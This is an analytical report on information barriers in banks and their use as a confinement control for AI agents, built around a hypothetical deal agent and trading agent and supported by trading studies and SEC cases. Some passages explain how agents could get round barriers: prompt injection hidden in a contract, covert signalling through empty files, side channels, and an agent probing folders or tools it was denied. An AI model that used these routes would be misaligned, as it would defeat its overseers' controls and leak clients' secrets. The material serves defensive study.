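# How well information barriers work as a safety control for AI agents

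## What an information barrier is and how information gets across it

An information barrier is a set of rules and technical limits meant to stop information in one part of an organisation or system from reaching another. Banks have used these barriers, traditionally called Chinese walls in finance, for more than half a century to separate people who know a client's unannounced plans from people who trade shares. The same idea now applies to AI agents, because an agent that is limited in what it can read, remember or pass on can do less harm when it goes wrong. Each side of a barrier is a compartment, which consists of a body of data and the people and agents allowed to use it.

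A bank's information barrier, or wall, consists mostly of ordinary measures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent staff into 23 brokerage firms, and its *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990) describes separate floors and offices, limits on access to files and computers, code names for sensitive projects, and reviews of employees' trades. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) rules cover the use of information as well as its transfer. Under *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, a wall requires one part of a business to withhold information from another part's clients, or not to use it for them.

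Banks adopted walls because a single firm had come to owe conflicting duties. Varn (1984) explains in *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* that a firm that advises companies must keep their secrets and may not trade on material nonpublic information (MNPI), which is information that would matter to an investor and is not public. Yet the same firm owes its retail customers everything relevant it knows about a share it recommends. Merrill Lynch faced this conflict while preparing a bond issue for Douglas Aircraft. It learned in confidence that Douglas's earnings would fall far short of forecasts and told some favoured institutions, which sold Douglas shares (in late June 1966, according to SEC staff). Meanwhile, its retail arm was buying Douglas shares for customers who did not know this. Merrill Lynch adopted a written wall policy to settle the case in 1968, and US law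 has required brokers to maintain such procedures since 1988.

### A bank with two agents

An agent is a language model that plans and acts in steps, using tools such as search, email or a command line. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. The model does the planning, and ordinary software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds back the results. Limits set in the harness apply no matter what the model writes.

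Suppose a bank runs two AI agents. The deal agent reads draft contracts and valuations and writes memos for a team advising on the secret takeover of a listed company, the target. The trading agent helps a desk that buys and sells shares, including the target's. If the trading agent learns of the bid, the desk can buy the target's shares before the announcement pushes the price up, which would be insider trading.

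*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes a similar pair of agents, one permitted to read the deal room and the other to message the trading desk. A breach occurs only if the message draws on what the first agent read. Access control, the rules on who may read or change which data, checks one action at a time and so misses the breach. Information-flow control labels data and tracks where it goes after an agent has read it, so that the system can block forbidden transfers. A deliberate, authorised release across a barrier is called a declassification. Banks have long done this by bringing a research analyst "over the wall", after which compliance staff watch the analyst as a temporary member of the deal team.

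The target's name can be in the model's weights, its context window, its stored memory, or the tools and files the agent can reach, such as mailboxes, shared folders and logs. Weights are the numbers set during training, and they store whatever the model learned. If the bank trains one model on its deal files and runs both agents on it, the trading agent starts work with deal material already in its weights. The worst case is memorisation, where a model stores training text so closely that someone can recover it. The context window is the text the model can see while it works on a task. Stored memory consists of notes that the harness saves and loads into later tasks.

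Clearing the context window therefore leaves a lot of information in place. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) examined one coding agent from the inside and counted six channels through which it survived a context reset. None was the network, so cutting the network connection would not have closed any of them. This is one researcher's count for one agent, and the number will differ for other agents. The AgentLeak benchmark classifies leaks by where they come out: final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and artifacts. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tested its guardrails on AgentLeak but left out shared memory, logs, and artifacts, so its AgentLeak results don't cover leaks such as a deal note left in a shared memory store.

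### Five ways across

The simplest failure is that an agent reads a file it should not have been able to open. Suppose the bank's document search indexes the deal folder by mistake. When the trading agent asks about the target company's industry, the search returns the draft offer letter. An agent that is only told to stay out of a folder can still open it. *GapLeak* (2026) includes a test condition in which a web agent gets a summary and is advised that it should normally be enough, but the sensitive files remain accessible. The attack studied in the paper combines a manipulated website with a summary that lacks one field the task needs, which gives the agent a plausible reason to open the full files.

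Information also crosses the barrier when an agent that is allowed to have it passes it on. For example, the deal agent might ask the trading agent how easily a large block of the target's shares would sell and mention why, or it might save a progress note to a memory store that both agents use. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats this as cross-context leakage, in which data from one context influences actions in another that has different privileges, users or sessions. Many tests cannot catch this leakage because they clear the agent's memory between tasks.

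An agent can infer restricted information without receiving any restricted text, sometimes from the way the barrier is enforced. The trading agent notices that compliance refuses its orders only in the target's shares, and infers that a deal is likely. Human analysts have made this kind of inference for decades. The SEC staff found that investment bankers who needed an analyst's help would try to ask without revealing the purpose, but the form of the request routinely gave it away. Firms also told the staff that if they stopped trading a client's shares, outsiders would guess why. For this reason, most firms keep a watch list, which compliance monitors privately, as well as a restricted list, which openly bans trading.

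A covert channel is a way to pass information through something that wasn't built for communication. Suppose the bank has blocked all messages between the two agents but left them a shared scratch folder. The deal agent creates an empty file with an ordinary name if the bid is going ahead, and the trading agent checks whether the file exists. The file has no content for a filter to inspect. However, both agents have to cooperate and share a code for what the file means.

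A side channel has no cooperating sender, a distinction that *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) also makes. The information comes from a measurable by-product of computing, such as timing or message size. If both agents run on one server, the trading agent's requests may slow down each evening while the deal agent works through hundreds of contracts. The slowdown doesn't reveal any names, but it does suggest that a large deal is close, and together with a rumour in the press that may be enough to trade on.

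### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) first explained why closing the obvious routes is not enough, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. Access control keeps the service away from everything else the customer owns, but the service has to read the data it works on and may send a copy to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent this. A leak usually leaves the customer no evidence, whereas a faulty computation produces wrong answers.

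Lampson listed leaks from the crude to the subtle. The service can store the data until its owner calls, write it to the owner's file, or send it in a message. It can also encode data in the bill, which the owner must see. If the system forbids reading and writing a file at the same time, a service that may only read can still signal by holding a file open for "one" and closing it for "zero". The owner's program detects the bit by trying to write to the file. Two more files synchronize the programs so that the service can send a stream of bits. The service can also signal by varying how heavily it loads the machine. Other programs add noise, but a suitable code gets the data across at some rate as long as the service has any effect on performance.

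Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. Under his more workable rules, the program must keep no memory between calls, and any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. The customer must determine everything that goes into the bill and into channels such as machine load, and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Where that would use too many resources, Lampson suggested capping the capacity of the covert channels and accepting some leakage. Steven Lipner's 1975 reply was more pessimistic. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that a system could close the storage routes and the legitimate ones, such as the bill, with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an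 unreasonable performance penalty.

Agents are harder to confine than Lampson's service. An agent that keeps notes between tasks breaks the no-memory rule, and every outside tool it calls must be confined too. Its legitimate output is also much longer than a bill. The deal agent writes memos of several thousand words, and its choice of wording alone can encode a company's name.

### Measuring a leak in bits

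A bank that accepts some leakage has to know how much, measured in bits. If an observer can tell N outcomes apart, one observation reveals at most log₂ N bits, which is called the channel capacity. *NIFuzz* (2025) gives the example of a program with four distinguishable outputs, which can leak 2 bits. If the target could be any of 500 listed companies, identifying it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. If the scratch-folder trick carries one bit a minute, it leaks the name in about nine minutes; at one bit a day, it takes about nine days, by which time the bid may be public. Whether a cap on leakage is low enough depends on the size of the secret and how long it has to be kept.

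How much information leaks also depends on what the observer already believed. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates the leak from a password check that returns only yes or no. One guess at a random 64-bit password yields about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no. If yes and no are equally likely, the same check yields a full bit. Similarly, when the market already gives even odds on a bid for the target, a refused order can tell a trader whether there is a bid, and that one bit is worth as much to the trader as the whole deal file.

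Leakage is usually measured as an average, mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where X is the secret, Y is what the observer sees, and H is uncertainty in bits. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) argues that an average suits a channel in constant use, whereas an attacker may get only one look. Min-entropy leakage measures how much that look improves the attacker's best guess. Suppose a fault shows the trading agent the target's name one time in a hundred and otherwise shows nothing. The mutual information is only 0.09 bits, but the chance of naming the target correctly rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, a sixfold gain, or 2.6 bits of min-entropy leakage. Min-entropy leakage is the better measure for a secret that does its damage the first time it gets out.

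Nobody can list every distinguishable memo an agent might write, so a tester may have to use a cruder measure, the leak rate, which is the share of test runs in which restricted information crosses the barrier. The tester can plant a canary, a unique made-up string, in the restricted data. If the string appears elsewhere, that proves a leak. This method detects copying but not inference, because a trading agent can work out the bid from refused orders without ever repeating the string.

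### Two aims, three kinds of agent

People build information barriers either to keep a secret from getting out or to keep an agent ignorant so that it can do less harm. Banks use them for both purposes. The client wants the bid kept secret, and the bank wants its traders kept ignorant of it so that they can go on trading, because the FCA rules do not treat people as knowing what a barrier kept from them. A barrier can easily fail at one purpose but not the other. If the deal agent emails the offer letter to a journalist, the bid is no longer secret, though the trading agent still knows nothing about it. If the trading agent correctly guesses the bid from public filings, it is no longer ignorant, even though no secret has left the deal compartment.

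Keeping an agent ignorant can be useful even when there is no secret to protect. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a document-writing system in which one agent checks drafts against the sources and another, the Critic, judges the argument without access to them. Waites argues that employees can ignore information barriers in banks, but an agent without programmatic access to a document cannot consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives. This is true of reading the document directly, but the Critic still learns whatever the draft repeats from the sources. The 474 writing tasks that Waites reports were observations of a working system, not a controlled experiment, so they do not show how much the barrier contributed.

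How strong a barrier must be depends on the agent behind it. A careless agent leaks information by accident, as when the deal agent pastes in a whole memo where one line would do. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which agents overshared during routine work, and notes that the usual remedies, such as better prompts and training, assume that the model will recognise when it is making a privacy decision.

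An attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A contract from the other side's lawyers might contain a hidden line telling the deal agent to send its notes to an outside address. Asking the agent to be more careful is a weak defence, because the same model reads the attack and decides what to disclose. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* moves the disclosure check out of the conversation and into a separate model call that the agent cannot choose to skip. This call compares the proposed output with protected records.

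In the third kind of leak, the agent actively looks for information it was denied. A trading agent under pressure to raise returns might guess folder names, try a different search tool, or ask the deal agent leading questions. Lists of forbidden tools work poorly against this. In Takashita's inventory, five of ten effects could still be achieved through the command line after every tool named for them was removed.

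A covert channel requires a sender who intends to pass information, so a careless agent won't create one, though it can still leak information through side channels and revealing requests. A hijacker can make an agent encode data covertly, but must get planted text in and data out, so blocking either path stops the theft. An agent that seeks restricted information on its own initiative needs no outsider and can try again. A barrier that blocks 90% of attempts will stop most of a careless agent's occasional leaks, but it has only about a 35% chance of blocking all of a determined agent's attempts if the agent makes ten independent ones.

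## Have barriers inside banks held? The evidence from trading data

Bank traders resemble the most difficult kind of agent, one that looks for information it was denied. Their pay depends on profits, and each new deal on the other side of the wall gives them another chance to learn something valuable. Researchers can't listen to every conversation between traders and bankers, so they study the trades. If one arm of a bank repeatedly trades as if it knew what another arm knew, information has probably crossed the wall.

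A single well-timed trade does little to prove that information leaked. In early 2007 Verizon hired JP Morgan to advise on a secret plan to buy Rural Cellular, a US mobile phone operator. JP Morgan held no Rural Cellular shares then, but its traders began buying them while its bankers were advising Verizon. The share price jumped 34% when Verizon announced the bid in July. When The Wall Street Journal asked about the purchases, the bank replied that its barriers had worked. Tuch, in *Financial conglomerates and information barriers*, uses the case to explain that such a reply is hard to disprove because a leak, skill or luck can each lead to the same purchase.

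Luck averages out over thousands of trades, but skill does not. A bank that lends to carmakers probably understands carmakers, so its traders may do well in car shares without hearing anything from the loan officers. Researchers therefore need to compare trades where skill is the same and only access to confidential information differs. Most of the disagreement between these studies is about how good that comparison is.

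### Trading before takeovers

*Pre-announcement merger trading by investment bank-affiliated mutual funds* (Mooney, 2020) studies banks that advise on mergers and also run mutual funds. Thomas Jefferson University's *Do Big Banks Skirt M&A Laws?* summarises the results for 3,846 mergers. The funds bought shares in about 22% of the takeover targets that their own bank was advising, compared with 2% of targets where the bank had no role. Mooney warns that this does not establish cause, because a bank may win advisory work from companies that its funds already follow and like. But the funds were more likely to sell all their shares in a target shortly before the parties announced that a merger was off, and long familiarity with a company explains that timing less well.

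*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) reviews several earlier studies that found the same kind of pattern. Massa and Rehman (2008) found that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from a bank affiliated with the fund. Jegadeesh and Tang (2010) found that advisers to takeover targets traded profitably before the takeovers. Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that investors who took part in a company's loan earned unusually high returns on its shares around major changes to the loan's terms.

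Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) came to the opposite conclusion. They examined how the clients and market-making desks of advising banks traded before takeovers and earnings announcements, and found little sign that anyone was using the adviser's knowledge. They had records of individual trades and argued that their result cast doubt on studies with coarser data, typically quarterly reports of holdings. A quarterly report gives a fund's position at the end of March, for example, but doesn't show whether the fund bought before or after news in February. Mooney's study uses public records, so it may be open to the same objection.

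A null result on recorded trades can miss leaks, because a banker who wants to leak has good reason to avoid the bank's own accounts. Betzer, Gider and Limbach (2022), in *Do Financial Advisors Matter for M&A Pre-Announcement Returns?*, cite research on insider-trading enforcement cases in which a tip passed through an average of three links before it reached the investor. They therefore studied the target's share price rather than who was trading. In 5,316 US takeovers announced between 1990 and 2014, the target's shares rose by an average of 4.8% more than the market would explain in the ten trading days before the announcement.

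How far the price rose depended on which bank was advising the bidder. The early rise differed by 3.9 percentage points between advisers at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and advisers with large early rises in the past two or three years continued to have them. To check that their test was not finding patterns in noise, Betzer and colleagues randomly reassigned the advisers to deals 10,000 times. The real test statistics were more than two standard deviations from the random average. After the SEC brought insider-trading cases against senior employees of an adviser, early price rises in the adviser's later deals fell by about a third of a standard deviation. There was no significant change after cases against junior employees.

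A rising price is a sign that the news reached somebody, who may have been a hedge fund, a banker's neighbour or the bank's own trading desk. Some advisers may even leak deliberately to help the client. The study is good evidence that banks differ in how well they keep secrets, but it can't show whether the news leaked across the barrier between the bankers and the traders.

### What German banks bought before the news

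Testing that wall directly requires data on both what a bank knew and what it traded. Haselmann and colleagues obtained both for Germany from 2012 to 2017. The central bank's credit register showed which banks lent to each company, and the financial supervisor, BaFin, had a record of every trade by every bank with a German licence. They counted a bank as a company's relationship bank if it was the largest lender or provided at least a quarter of the company's loans. Their data cover about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, made around the time of 39,994 corporate events.

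Lenders learn about changes at a company before investors do. Loan contracts require borrowers to report material changes in the business, and a company that plans a takeover often asks its bank for the money first. EU law forbids the bank to trade on that knowledge, but it allows the bank's traders to deal in the borrower's shares if an information barrier keeps the knowledge from them.

The authors first compared each bank's trading in its borrowers with its trading in other companies, and found that the borrowers' shares earned about 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points more a year. Skill could explain that difference, so they then looked at events that skill should not help much with, such as unscheduled profit warnings and special dividends. For each event, they compared banks that had lent to the company with banks that had not. They also compared each bank's trades in borrowers with its trades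 in other companies in the same industry.

Before unscheduled good news, relationship banks bought more of the company's shares than other banks did. The difference was 0.20 basis points (0.002%) of all the company's shares, or 2,000 shares for a company with 100 million. Before bad news, they sold more than other banks, by 0.07 basis points. They began building these positions up to four weeks ahead and reversed them in the weeks after the news.

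The amounts are small, and the direction of the trades is more informative. A bank trading at random would trade in the right direction both before and after an event 25% of the time. The actual figure across all banks and events was 25.7%. It was 6.2 percentage points higher for banks with a lending relationship with the company when the event was unscheduled and moved the share price by more than 2%.

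That number gives a rough estimate of the leak rate if we assume that a desk with the information always trades the right way and a desk without it trades at random. An increase from 25% to about 31% then means that information reached the desk in roughly 8% of these events (0.062 divided by 0.75). If informed traders sometimes hold back or get the timing wrong, the true rate is higher. Even a leak rate of 8% is lucrative. The paper estimates the extra trading profit at about €400,000 per relationship per quarter, or about €4.4 million a quarter for the average relationship bank, which had 11 such companies.

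The trading advantage appeared only while the loan was running, whereas expertise in a company should develop before a bank wins it as a client and outlast the loan. The advantage was also larger in the quarter after a new loan, when the bank had just examined the borrower's affairs. The most convincing test involves companies to which the bank had never lent. When a borrower and one of these companies had news together, such as a joint venture or a lawsuit, the borrower's bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the right way in the other company's shares. The bank had no advantage around that company's other news, which it should have had if it were simply good at picking shares.

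The trading also looked as if it was meant to be hidden. Relationship banks built their profitable positions from many small trades, and a bank changed its style of trading in a given company when the lending relationship began or ended. The effect disappeared for news that moved the price by more than 10%, and almost all the insider-trading prosecutions in BaFin's annual reports for those years involved moves of that size. This may also be a sign of concealment, but very large price moves are rarer, which makes any effect harder to detect, so the trading style is better evidence.

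### A leak from above the wall

A bank's traders may act on information from the lending side without a tip from a loan officer. German and EU banking rules require a central risk department that sees the whole bank's lending and trading. Haselmann and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates. Suppose the trading desk has bet against a borrower's shares, and the lending side then learns that good news is coming. The risk managers are not allowed to tell the desk, but they set limits on how much it can have at stake. If they tighten the limit on this company, the desk has to close its bet. It has then acted on the news without hearing it, and it may guess why the limit changed.

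The data fit this account. Banks were more likely to close an existing bet against a borrower's shares before the borrower had unscheduled good news, and to sell shares they already held before unscheduled bad news. The paper acknowledges that direct tips would produce the same pattern, so it is plausible but not established that the information passes through the risk department. If it does, a stricter wall between lenders and traders would not stop it, because the rules that protect the bank from large losses require information from both sides to be combined in one place.

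The study can show that information crosses banks' ethical walls, but not how much more would have crossed without them, because all the banks in it were supposed to have walls. Measuring what a wall stops would require a similar group of firms with no wall. The economist Ata Can Bertay therefore goes too far in telling ProMarket that the study shows ethical walls to be ineffective and that regulators need new approaches.

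### Testing walls in the shekel market

Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, found such a group in the market for Israeli shekels. A currency dealer trades with investment funds all day and learns from their orders who is about to buy or sell. International banking groups own both dealers and funds. These groups keep a wall between the dealer and their funds, but not between the funds themselves. The Bank of Israel gave the researchers access to about 20 million trades from January 2019 to March 2024, with the names of the parties. Dealers traded about $2.8 billion a day with outside funds, but made only four trades with funds in their own group in the whole period, worth $5.51 in total.

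The authors identify days on which a dealer makes a trade in the top 0.1% of its own trades by value. Traders tend to trade in larger amounts when they know something valuable, so this is when a leak would be worth most. The authors then measure how much the group's own funds trade from five trading days before the large trade to five trading days after it. They express each fund's volume in standard deviations, which show how large a change is relative to how much that fund's trading normally varies.

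A fund might be busy that day simply because the central bank has changed interest rates. To remove such effects, the authors use unrelated funds, which do not belong to the dealer's group and never trade with it. The method is called difference-in-differences:

response = (affiliated fund after − affiliated fund before) − (unrelated fund after − unrelated fund before)

If the affiliated fund's volume rises by 0.9 standard deviations and the unrelated fund's by 0.7, the response is 0.2. The subtraction removes the effects of public news and the market-wide effects of a large trade. It would not remove the effect of a source that only the dealer and its affiliated fund share, such as a subscription to the same research service. But information from such a source would sometimes reach the fund first, and the fund's volume would then start rising before the dealer's large trade. The data show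 no such early rise.

Finding no response means little unless the method can detect a leak where one exists. Two checks tested whether it can. The first applied the same test to outside funds that often trade with the dealer, because earlier research had established that dealers share information with their regular clients. It excluded any fund that traded with the dealer on the day or in the next five days, since those trades would raise the fund's volume automatically. The second applied the test to pairs of funds in the same group, where there is no wall. Both checks showed clear responses. The responses disappeared for medium-sized and very small trades, which supports the idea that large trades mark the arrival of valuable information.

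| Firm making the large trade | Firm whose volume the authors measured | Wall between them | Response on the day (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Fund in the same group | Yes | None detected; test excludes more than 0.53 |
| Dealer | Outside fund that often trades with it | Separate companies | 0.76 |
| Fund | Dealer in the same group | Yes | None detected; test excludes more than 0.082 |
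| Fund | Outside dealer that often trades with it | Separate companies | 0.18 |
| Fund | Fund in the same group, using different dealers | No | 1.80 |
| Fund | Fund in the same group, sharing a dealer | No | 3.15 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the walls work and that these firms would share information heavily without them. The second claim has strong support, because funds with a common owner and no wall responded more than twice as much as the dealers' regular clients did.

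The test for leaks from dealers to their own group's funds rules out only responses above 0.53 standard deviations, about 70% of the response among regular clients. It would therefore miss a leak half as large as what dealers tell their clients. The comparison with unwalled funds is stronger evidence that the wall works, because their response was 1.80 standard deviations, more than three times that limit. If walled-off funds would otherwise have shared information as freely as unwalled ones, the wall stopped at least 70% of the same-day response.

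A slower leak would be harder to detect. Averaged over the day of the trade and the five days after it, the estimate for walled-off funds is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.20, so the true value could be as high as about 0.41. The corresponding averages for regular clients (0.15) and unwalled funds (0.24) are both well inside that range. The estimate is imprecise because most funds rarely trade shekels. The median fund made 18 trades in over five years. The paper calls its result a precise null, which is too strong for leaks from dealers to funds. The evidence on leaks from funds to dealers is better, at least for the day of the trade.

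One subgroup of firms does not fit the conclusion. When a dealer and a fund in the same group both specialised in currency swaps (agreements to exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange), each responded to the other's large trades. The fund's response was 1.95 and the dealer's was 0.45, both statistically significant. This may be chance, since many subgroups were tested, or a copying error, since the fund's standard error also appears beside a different subgroup in another table. The result still deserves attention because firms with the same specialty have the most use for each other's information.

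The paper is still changing. A later abstract on a faculty page at the Wharton School, where Wang works, refers to 23 million trades. Nathan's *CV* (2026) still lists the paper as a working paper.

### Why the studies disagree

One explanation is that regulators became stricter. Tuch argued, some years after the 2008 financial crisis, that the law relied on barriers more than their record justified. Courts and regulators treat a bank with a barrier as several separate firms, which frees it from conflicting duties to its clients. Yet the barriers often failed. Inspectors could read a bank's policies, but after a suspicious trade they had almost no way to tell whether the barrier had worked, and the bank could cite it in its defence either way. Clients put little pressure on banks to do better, partly because other people bore the losses, such as investors who sold shares to a trading desk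 with inside information.

According to Lee and colleagues, this changed after the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. Regulators began examining the walls themselves and fining firms for weak ones without having to show that anyone had misused information. Most of the studies that found leaks use data from before these changes took hold, and the German data end in 2017, when regulators were still phasing in the new rules. Israeli authorities do not enforce the walls in the shekel market, but the banking groups there also operate in the United States and answer to the SEC.

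The drop in early price rises after cases against senior staff suggests that enforcement can reduce leaks. But the shekel data begin in 2019, so without an earlier period for comparison they cannot show that enforcement made the difference. Some evidence suggests that leaks continued despite tighter rules. Kondor and Pintér (2022, cited by Lee and colleagues) studied a period after the crisis and found that funds earned more when their affiliated dealer did more business with well-connected clients. Germany's own 2013 reform required banks with very large trading operations to move trading for their own account into a separate subsidiary. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the reform, but the law had many exceptions and left risk management centralised.

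The banks' internal structure probably matters more. The shekel dealers and the funds in their groups did almost no business with each other, so they gave up little by being strictly separated. In the German banks, lenders and traders shared a risk department that had to act on what both were doing. The information also differed in value. An advantage in currency trading fades within days, whereas trading desks in the German study had weeks to prepare for the important unscheduled events. Those events moved share prices by an average of 6.5%.

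The studies' methods explain much of the remaining difference. If the walls in the shekel market leaked at the rough German rate of 8%, and each leak affected a fund as strongly as sharing between unwalled funds does, the average response would be 0.08 × 1.80, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The shekel test from dealers to funds cannot exclude an average response below 0.53 standard deviations, so it would have missed this leak. The two studies are therefore compatible. Walls can stop most of the information that would otherwise flow between two parts of a bank and still let through some worth millions of euros.

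### Which conditions carry over to AI agents

In many AI systems, the closest counterpart to the risk department is the orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents and collects their results. It often sees both sides of a barrier. Suppose the bank with the deal agent and the trading agent adds a third agent to control risk. The risk agent reads the deal files, sees that the bank will soon be exposed to the target, and lowers the trading agent's limit for the target's shares. The trading agent has received no deal documents, but it can learn something from the new limit. This leak depends on where decisions are made and doesn't require greed or dishonesty, so there is no reason to expect agents to be free of it.

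AI agents with no barrier between them probably also share information heavily, as unwalled funds do, but for different reasons. Funds share because their common owner profits, while agents share because developers give them the same tools and memory and tell them to cooperate. Giving funds or agents separate names and tasks does not create a barrier between them.

Deterrence transfers poorly from bankers to AI agents. A banker who sees a senior colleague prosecuted has a career and perhaps liberty to lose. An agent has neither, so a fine can only influence the people who build and run it. The shekel dealers' good record therefore offers more reassurance about agents if separate systems and offices stopped information from leaking than if fear of the SEC did. We cannot tell from the study which was responsible.

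Unlike bankers, agents don't meet at clubs or live next door to investors, and their messages travel through software that can record them. A bank can therefore inspect and restrict far more of what passes between two agents than between two employees. But it can also easily use the same model, with the same weights, to advise on a secret takeover and to trade the target's shares, though it would never give both jobs to one person.

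Companies also tend to deploy agents together because their work is connected. The deal agent sends its memo to an agent that checks legal risks, which sends a summary to another that plans the bank's funding. The German banks are a better model for such a system than the shekel dealers and their affiliated funds, which had only four trades between them in five years. To function, the German banks had to combine information from both sides somewhere.

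## How barriers in financial firms have failed: the enforcement cases

Trading data can show that information probably crossed a wall, but rarely how. Enforcement cases are better evidence of how it crossed, because investigators can demand a firm's emails, access rules and compliance records. The cases can't show how often walls fail, since regulators pursue only the failures they find. Most firms also settle without admitting anything, so many of the facts come from the SEC's account alone.

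### The duty to keep a working barrier

Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires every registered broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written procedures against the misuse of MNPI. The procedures must be reasonably designed for the firm's business. The House committee behind the 1988 law that created this duty expected firms to "vigilantly review, update, and enforce" their procedures as well as write them, as quoted in the SEC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Advisors, LLC* (2014). A similar section of another act covers investment advisers.

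A firm can therefore break the law by having no procedures for a new line of business, by letting old procedures go out of date, or by ignoring good ones, even if nobody misused information. The SEC must prove that somebody traded on a secret to win an insider-trading case, but it can win a Section 15(g) case by proving that the firm did too little to prevent such trading.

How much a firm must do to comply with Section 15(g) remains unclear. When the trading firm Virtu asked a court to dismiss a case under that section in August 2024, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier decision was on point, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). Firms have to work out the standard mostly from settlements.

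### A shared password at Virtu

Virtu Americas carried out orders for large institutional investors and also traded for its own profit, and it said it kept the two businesses apart. The SEC (2023) alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates, including the traders who worked for the firm's own profit, could open a database of customers' completed trades. They needed only one of two generic usernames and passwords, which staff widely knew and often shared.

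Large investors often split an order into pieces and trade them over several days, so their completed trades can hint at what they will trade next. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell two million shares and sells 400,000 on Monday. A trader who sees Monday's sales can guess that more will follow and sell before the fund pushes the price down. The database gave the customer's name, the security, the price, the volume, and whether the customer was buying or selling. It did not contain future orders, the most valuable information for a trader, but the complaint, which the law firm Katten quotes, points out that the records could reveal them.

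The shared passwords also made misuse hard to detect, because a log can't show who opened the database if everyone logs in under the same name. The SEC alleged that Virtu Americas did not know which employees were opening the database and so could not test for misuse, as the law firm Sidley reports in *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023).

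Virtu replied that there was no evidence, or even an allegation, of improper access or use, according to Global Trading's *Virtu comes out swinging against the SEC*. Virtu was right that there was no allegation, but the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the firm could not have identified a culprit from its own records. Virtu also said that other policies had reduced the risk, and that it had itself told SEC examiners about the open database.

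While the database was open, Virtu told some customers that only employees who needed their data could see it. The SEC therefore also accused Virtu Americas and its parent company of misleading customers. The judge allowed those claims to proceed, but the SEC dropped them in the settlement of December 2025. Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a court order not to violate Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). The SEC relied only on the open access in its case against Virtu, whereas in a similar case in 2011 it had alleged that a firm's traders used customers' order information.

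### A chief executive on both sides at Sidoti

Sidoti & Company published research on small listed companies and did investment banking work for some of them. In November 2014 its founder and chief executive started a hedge fund of about $2 million to invest largely in the same companies. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Sidoti & Company, LLC* (2017), the chief executive also controlled the research and banking departments, led the sales team and had authority over the fund's trades. Sidoti had written policies on MNPI for research and banking, but for eight months it had no policy to stop the chief executive from using those departments' confidential information to trade for the fund.

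Sidoti also kept a list of stocks that its employees could not trade for themselves. Between November 2014 and May 2015, the fund traded stocks on this list 126 times, or about five times a week. These trades do not necessarily indicate misuse of MNPI. A stock could be on the list because Sidoti was publishing research on it, and the fund was meant to buy such stocks. An arithmetic formula also generally determined the fund's trades. The law firm Dechert notes in *SEC Fines Broker-Dealer for Inadequate Information Barriers* that the SEC did not charge anyone with misusing MNPI. But the trades do reveal a gap in the rule, which barred the chief executive from buying these stocks personally but allowed buying them for the fund.

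After SEC examiners raised concerns, Sidoti wrote new rules in July 2015. It banned the fund from trading listed stocks, physically separated its divisions, began monitoring email and barred employees from joining both research and sales calls. The SEC still found a violation because Sidoti lacked adequate procedures to enforce these rules. Physical separation also does little when the same person runs all the divisions. Sidoti closed the fund that October and later paid a $100,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

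### Four missed warnings at Wells Fargo Advisors

The facts are firmer in a 2014 case against Wells Fargo Advisors, a large retail broker, because the firm admitted them. In *Wells Fargo Advisors Admits Failing to Maintain Controls and Producing Altered Document* (2014), the SEC called its charges the first against a broker-dealer for failing to protect a customer's MNPI. The SEC had brought charges over weak MNPI controls in general before, and the order cites a case from 1994.

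In 2010, Waldyr Prado, a broker in the Miami office of Wells Fargo Advisors, learned from a customer that the private equity firm 3G Capital planned to buy Burger King. The customer was investing in the fund 3G would use for the purchase. According to the SEC, Prado bought Burger King shares and tipped off other customers, and together they made over $2 million. A wall between departments could not have stopped this, because Prado both knew the secret and placed the trades. The firm had to rely on noticing suspicious trades, and it had four good chances to do so.

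On August 27, five business days before the announcement, an automatic alert showed that one of Prado's customers had 45% of an account in Burger King shares. A supervisor closed the alert without taking action. On September 2, the day of the announcement, another supervisor closed an alert showing that Prado's own account was 47% Burger King shares. Neither supervisor knew that Prado and three of his customers held the four largest Burger King positions at the firm.

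A compliance officer learned this in a review that began the same day. The officer also found that all four had bought shares in the ten days before the announcement, that Prado and Burger King were both in Miami, and that Prado, the customers and the buyer were all Brazilian. The officer closed the review with "no findings". Later that month, anti-money-laundering staff checked a $50 million transfer for the customer's investment in the takeover. Prado gave them documents about the investment that were dated before the public announcement, and nobody asked how a broker had obtained them.

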